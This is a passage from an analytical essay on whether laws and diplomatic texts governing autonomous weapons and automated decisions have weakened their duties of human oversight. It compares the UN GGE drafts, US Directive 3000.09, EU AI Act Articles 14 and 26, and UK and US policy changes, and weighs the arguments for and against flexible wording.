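| Text | Time | Information | Authority | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's 2013 requirements | Not named | "Adequate" information about the target, the area and the weapon | A positive action to start each attack | Not named |
| 2017 EU guidelines on automated decisions | Not named | All the relevant data | Authority to change the decision | "Competence" |
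| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not named | An interface that trained operators readily understand | An opportunity for judgment | Required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Perhaps part of "necessary support" | Ability to understand the system and interpret its output | Required | Required |

Of the texts compared here, the AI Act lists the most requirements for human overseers, but its main gap is that it doesn't ensure they have enough time. Sheridan and Verplank's phrase "plenty of time" is a better model, though it is almost fifty years old. A rule could also limit how many cases one person reviews in an hour, and an inspector could check this against the logs.

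Even these four conditions may not be enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds self-control and intentions that fit the role. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested could reject the software's advice and knew it was biased, but many had other priorities. A loan officer who meets all four conditions may likewise have a bonus that depends on something other than fairness.

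## Whether the new wording weakened the duties

Missing conditions such as time are one complaint about the newer texts. A broader complaint is that governments have gradually required less of people while continuing to promise human control. In September 2026 Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, a Spanish newspaper article, made that charge in the headline: the UN defines autonomous weapons "pero diluye su control" (but dilutes control over them). As an argument, it has four premises:

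1. Earlier wording required a person to do more.
2. Later wording requires less.
3. The later texts still read as promises of human control.
4. The growing autonomy of machines drove the change.

If the first two premises are both true, the duties weakened. The other two are about whether the wording misleads people and why it changed, so a reader could accept that the duties weakened but reject the explanation for the new wording.

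### How much the early phrases required

Many of the early phrases were not binding. Human Rights Watch's three loop categories and Article 36's "meaningful human control" came from campaign papers, and Lord Astor's promise that weapons would always be under human control was a ministerial statement. If the 2026 UN report is weaker than Article 36's proposal, that difference doesn't show that a duty was weakened, because the proposal was a campaign group's opening demand.

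Some early duties were real, though. France's 1978 act barred judges from basing certain decisions on a computed profile at all, and the GDPR prohibits many solely automated decisions. The military also had some strict rules, but not always in its published policy. According to a 2021 Pentagon press release on small unmanned aircraft, quoted by DiNapoli, the rules of engagement "still require a human in the loop". Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against such aircraft, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Directive 3000.09 never required this. The stricter rule was in operational orders, which commanders can loosen without changing the directive.

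The word "human" was attached to "control" for part of the UN negotiations and then detached, so the drafts don't show a steady decline either. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces an early version in which "control with regard to weapon systems" is needed and, in a separate sentence, "human judgement is essential". Only "judgement" was explicitly described as human, as in the report that states adopted two years later. By November 2024 the draft treated "human control and judgement" as essential, according to Digital Watch. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns, so in the final week campaigners lost wording that they wanted but that the first drafts had not contained.

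### The main texts compared

The table compares five pairs of texts on the six questions about oversight clauses. Each mark shows how the later text compares with the earlier one. The last row covers other clauses of the same texts.

| Question | US directive, 2012 to 2023 | UN texts, December 2025 to September 2026 | UK rule, before and after 2025 | EU, 2019 guidelines to Article 14 | US memoranda, 2024 to 2025 |
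|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Tighter: names the officials responsible | Unchanged | Unchanged | Tighter: binds providers, and deployers through Article 26 | Unchanged |
| Which human must act? | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Tighter: Article 26 requires competence and authority | Unchanged |
| What must that person do? | Unchanged | Looser: no approval of changed mission parameters | Tighter: involvement must be "meaningful" | Tighter: a list of abilities | Looser: "suitable" oversight |
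| Over which decision? | Unchanged | Unchanged | Looser: the restriction mainly covers sensitive data | Looser: only high-risk systems | Looser: no list of decisions AI may not take alone |
| At what moment? | Unchanged | Unchanged | Looser: often only after a refusal | Tighter: while the system is in use | Looser: a human only on appeal |
| By what standard, and with what force? | Unchanged | Unchanged: not binding | Looser: permission with safeguards | Tighter: law with fines, once it applies | Looser: a fail-safe only "when practicable" |
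| Other clauses | Mixed | Mixed | Tighter: a duty to inform people | Tighter: logs and monitoring | Unchanged |

Only the American memoranda clearly meet the definition of weakening, because they loosen the duties on several points and tighten them on none. Under the strict test, the British reform counts as a trade because it defines human involvement and adds a duty to inform people. But for most loan applicants, the reform replaced a prohibition mainly with a definition and a notice.

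The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is roughly as strict overall as the 2012 version. Its key sentence requires as much as before, and its limits on area and time are firmer, but it allows more exemptions from senior review.

The UN texts are harder to classify. The December 2025 draft listed legal reviews of new weapons among the things that states "should" conduct. By the last day of the talks the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", judging by Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript. The new wording is tighter but adds little, because states that have joined Additional Protocol I already have to review new weapons, and Türkiye, which has not joined, read the word as adding nothing. The texts also lost the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the rule on changes to mission parameters. These losses should count for more than the gain on legal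 reviews because they affect the paragraphs on human control, which Panama's delegate called "the heart of our discussion" in another United Nations transcript.

The GGE on LAWS had also moved towards agreeing on the deleted ban. According to the December draft's opening lines, the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the draft's wording, though nothing was settled until everything was. Removing the ban was therefore a retreat from a provisional agreement, not just the rejection of one side's proposal.

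Whether the new wording looks weaker depends heavily on which earlier text it is compared with. The adopted UN report demands more than the 2019 guiding principles, which called mainly for human responsibility and some form of human-machine interaction. Article 14 is stricter than the voluntary EU guidelines but looser in several places than the Commission's 2021 proposal. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that even the December 2025 draft worried observers in January, because they thought some of its changes weakened the text. Comparisons that always start from the strictest draft will always show a decline, so the fairest baseline is the rule in force or, where there is none, the last text that the negotiators shared.

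### Duties that the later texts added

The December 2025 draft covered testing, training and the design of screens, which the phrase "in the loop" does not. States were to test weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", train commanders and operators, and provide understandable interfaces. The draft also called for measures against automation bias and required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. The chair told the preparatory meeting in September that the adopted report keeps "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", according to the United Nations transcript.

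These duties can protect civilians better than a badly designed approval step. If a munition's software can't distinguish a bus from a mobile radar, a realistic test would probably reveal the fault before any army received the weapon, whereas an operator with a few seconds per target might miss it repeatedly. But testing can't help when the software works as designed and a bus stops beside a real radar. Someone then has to notice the bus and be able to call off the strike, or the commander must already have set limits that keep the munition away from the road.

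Design duties and human control prevent different accidents, and a text can contain both, but the negotiators weakened both in the final week. According to Hankyoreh 21, Italy's delegate had defended traceability and explainability as safeguards that help the people responsible for a weapon find its biases and prevent unintended engagements. The adopted report contains neither term. This makes it hard to argue that states traded some human control for better engineering.

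### Whether the new texts still sound like promises

The charge of misleading wording fits the British reform best. "Meaningful human involvement" sounds more protective than "solely automated", but the new law lets companies automate many decisions that the old law barred them from automating.

The charge is weaker for the UN report, because critics noticed the change. Campaigners objected to the new word order, newspapers reported that the text diluted control, and Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The key sentence of Directive 3000.09 never promised control. The misleading promises came mostly from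 officials who summarized the directive as a rule that a human is always in the loop.

Researchers could test how the wording affects people who don't follow the subject. Each participant would read one of several clauses, then say whether it would allow a weapon to choose its own target, or a bank to refuse a loan without anyone reading the file. If most readers of the looser clauses wrongly answered no, the wording would be misleading, whatever its drafters intended.

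### Growing autonomy and other causes

If growing autonomy drove the change, wording should loosen first where machines have taken over the most work, and stay the same where their role has not changed. Weapons fit this pattern reasonably well. General O'Shaughnessy wanted humans "on" the loop because decisions had to be faster, and Hankyoreh 21 reports that big military spenders such as the United States, China, Russia and Israel are developing weapons with less human involvement. Loans fit less well, because computers could already refuse applicants automatically in 1995, when the EU restricted the practice, but Britain relaxed its rule only in 2025. Better software may have made the old rule more burdensome to keep, but that would be at most an indirect effect of autonomy.

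Deregulation explains the civilian changes more directly. The White House replaced its 2024 memorandum after about a year. The change of president was a more obvious difference over that period than the improvement in AI. The British government presented its reform as a way to simplify complex rules and encourage innovation. Yet governments can reduce burdens without rewriting the human's role, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems but kept the wording of Article 14.

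Military competition probably explains why some states resist precise duties. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have "big advantages", including a smaller humanitarian impact. The United States worries about restrictions that its enemies would ignore. Competition and autonomy are hard to separate as causes, because armies compete partly by building more autonomous weapons. Commercial secrecy may be another reason. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, said that nothing in the UN report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

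Consensus bargaining best explains how the UN safeguards disappeared. All 128 parties have to accept the result, and the convention has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). (Its 2003 protocol concerns clearing unexploded munitions.) According to a United Nations transcript, the Philippines' delegate particularly regretted the deletion of one paragraph but supported the decision because the draft was "a possible balance among different positions". EJIL: Talk! reports that the chair defended another change, to the definition of the weapons, as a way to avoid terms that delegations might understand differently. A chair who removes every disputed term will tend to remove the specific ones, because vague terms give delegations less to dispute.

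Under majority voting, the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would quite possibly have survived. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text. They were endorsing versions from between May 2025 and the start of the final session, and those versions still had most of the safeguards. Of the 26 states that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

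But the consensus rule explains only why a few objections were enough, not why those states objected, so competition or growing autonomy could also have played a part.

Drafting style accounts for the change from "shall" to "will" in Directive 3000.09 and for little else.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The UN transcripts record many of the states that asked for a deletion and the reasons they gave. Researchers could compare the requests with each state's weapons programmes. If states without autonomous weapons asked for deletions as often as states that were building them, growing autonomy in weapons would explain little about the requests. The stated reasons are less useful, because a delegate who objects for strategic reasons can usually give a legal reason instead.

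Another test would be to see whether the same clause survives in a forum that decides by vote. If a majority of states negotiated a treaty outside the convention and kept the ban on unpredictable effects, the convention's consensus rule would look like the decisive factor, although the states most opposed to the ban might have stayed away. For civilian rules, one could check whether only deregulating governments loosen clauses on human review, or whether governments that are adding rules elsewhere do so too.

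Counts of the terms across many documents would help, but the existing counts were made for other purposes. Green's comparison of 41 policies does not follow successive versions of the same policy, so it can't show a trend. Automated Decision Research counts governments' positions rather than the phrases in texts.

A better study would have two people independently code every version of each text since 1978 on the six questions. It would also record how autonomous the systems were, how the forum made decisions, and whether the text was binding. Counting the word "human" would not be enough, because a text could mention humans often without requiring anything of them, and Directive 3000.09 changed "human operator" to "operator" in 2023 without removing any duty.

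### How practice changes a vague norm

A duty can also weaken while its wording stays the same. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018) argued that the debate over law and ethics misses the way weapons can shape norms. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they explained that developing and using autonomous weapons can produce new understandings of when and how force is appropriate, "outside and beyond international law" (Bode and Huelss, 2017). They cite the security scholar Herbert Lin's comparison with submarines. A 1936 protocol required submarine crews to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. In the Second World War both sides sank ships without warning, though nobody had repealed the rule.

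Bode and Huelss's later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (2022), applies the idea to air defence. Systems that detect and shoot down missiles have had autonomous features for decades. According to the book's summary, these systems have already changed norms gradually by setting "emerging standards for what counts as meaningful human control". Engineers might automate a step because people are too slow at it, and crews might then get used to supervising the step instead of performing it. Governments might describe the arrangement as normal and responsible, and diplomats might later use the existing systems as examples of acceptable control.

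Horowitz and Scharre derived their standard for meaningful human control from weapons already in use. This is a sensible way to avoid an unrealistic standard, but a standard based on accepted practice can't be used to show that the practice already involves too little control.

According to the review *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book mainly argues that international law is indeterminate in how norms on the use of force form. If that is right, the table above shows only part of the change. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has remained since 2012, but what reviewers accept as appropriate may have changed a lot, and the department doesn't have to publish their decisions.

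It is hard to show that practice changed a norm, because militaries rarely publish what people considered acceptable beforehand. Many governments may also see air defence as a special case that sets no precedent for attacks on a valley or a city. Practice can also make a norm stricter, as when British forces had a person monitor each Brimstone strike even though the missile could find its own targets. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon effectively applies a standard of meaningful human control already, "albeit in a disjointed form", although American diplomats reject the phrase.

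### Regulating the person and the machine together

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) question whether requiring more human involvement is the right aim. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They say policymakers fall into this trap when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, hoping to combine the strengths of both. The result may be a slow machine with an inattentive supervisor, because a person working with software has problems that neither has alone.

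Crootof and colleagues also point out that the law already affects whether people stay in the loop, often unintentionally. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, gives a bank a reason to keep an employee working alongside the software. But a rule that made hospitals liable whenever a doctor overrode a usually accurate program would push hospitals to take doctors out of the decision, even without requiring it.

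They propose deciding what the person is for and then regulating the whole system accordingly. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time and good information. Someone who is there to take responsibility needs a record of what they knew and decided. Someone who is there so that people can have their case heard by a human needs to be willing to listen, even if the software is more accurate. The key sentence of Directive 3000.09 does not specify which of these purposes the commander's judgment serves, and neither does the phrase "control and human judgment".

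Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown University, argued in *The Ironies of Automation Law* that humans and machines depend on each other, and that reactive policies neglect the design of the systems in which they work together. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in a Yale law journal, proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. Contracts currently help companies that create AI products distance themselves from the harm those products cause. For weapons, this would mean holding a manufacturer or procurement office answerable when nobody could have stopped a strike.

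By this standard, some later texts are an improvement even though they don't require prior human approval. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act at least require a competent overseer and an interface that makes oversight possible. But regulating the whole system can also dilute responsibility. If designers, trainers, planners and operators each contribute a little to human control, each can say that the crucial part was someone else's job. A system-wide rule still has to specify who can refuse and when.

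### The case for flexible wording

If 40 drones reach a warship within a minute, a rule that a person must approve every shot gives the operator a second and a half for each drone. The operator could approve everything by reflex, so that the rule protects nobody, or try to think and let the ship be hit. A flexible standard allows more judgment than 40 hurried approvals, because an officer can check that no airliner or fishing boat is in the area and then concentrate on one decision, whether to switch on the defences.

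The same flexibility can make the duty stricter elsewhere. Near a town, "appropriate" judgment could mean that a munition may not dive until an operator has looked at live video and consulted a second source. Drafters who had to write one fixed rule for both the ship and the town would probably choose something the navy could accept, and the town would get that weaker protection too. A fixed minimum also tends to become the target, and few organisations will require two approvals if the law requires only one.

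Fixed rules also become outdated. A requirement to press a button before each attack made sense when a person aimed each weapon, but it does little when software has supplied the target, the evidence and the recommendation. The law of war has lasted partly because terms like "feasible precautions" can become more demanding as technology improves. A commander with a live video feed has to check things that a commander in 1977 could not. Flexible wording can also persuade the states that own the weapons to join. A strict treaty without Russia or the United States would leave many of the most advanced systems unregulated.

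### The case against it

All of this depends on someone applying the standard honestly under pressure. The organisation that decides how much oversight is appropriate usually saves time, money or its own soldiers' lives by choosing less. Under the same wording, the officer who could demand live video near a town could also decide that the mission is too urgent for it, and in wartime that will often be the more tempting choice.

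Courts can correct this for some flexible rules. They decide, for example, what counts as a reasonable precaution in a factory, and their judgments gradually make the standard more precise. Courts rarely review military decisions this way, because the evidence is secret and the people harmed usually live in another country. Without outside review, practice determines what the standard requires, as Bode and Huelss describe. Austria's delegate warned the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law.

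Civilian rules have a milder version of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention but no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. Data protection authorities and courts can fill that gap, though, as the Amsterdam court did when it examined what Uber's reviewers had contributed.

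The case for flexibility is therefore much stronger for a bank than for an army. It is also mainly a case against requiring human approval of every action. The warship example isn't evidence against limits on area, duration or the number of engagements, since the officer can set all three before switching on the defences. A text can impose a few fixed minimums and leave the rest to judgment, as the December 2025 draft roughly did. It let the amount of control depend on the context but prohibited any use of these weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects. A warship on an empty sea could meet that condition, but a munition searching a busy valley without a radio link might not. When the negotiators deleted the prohibition, they kept the flexibility but removed much of what made it safe.
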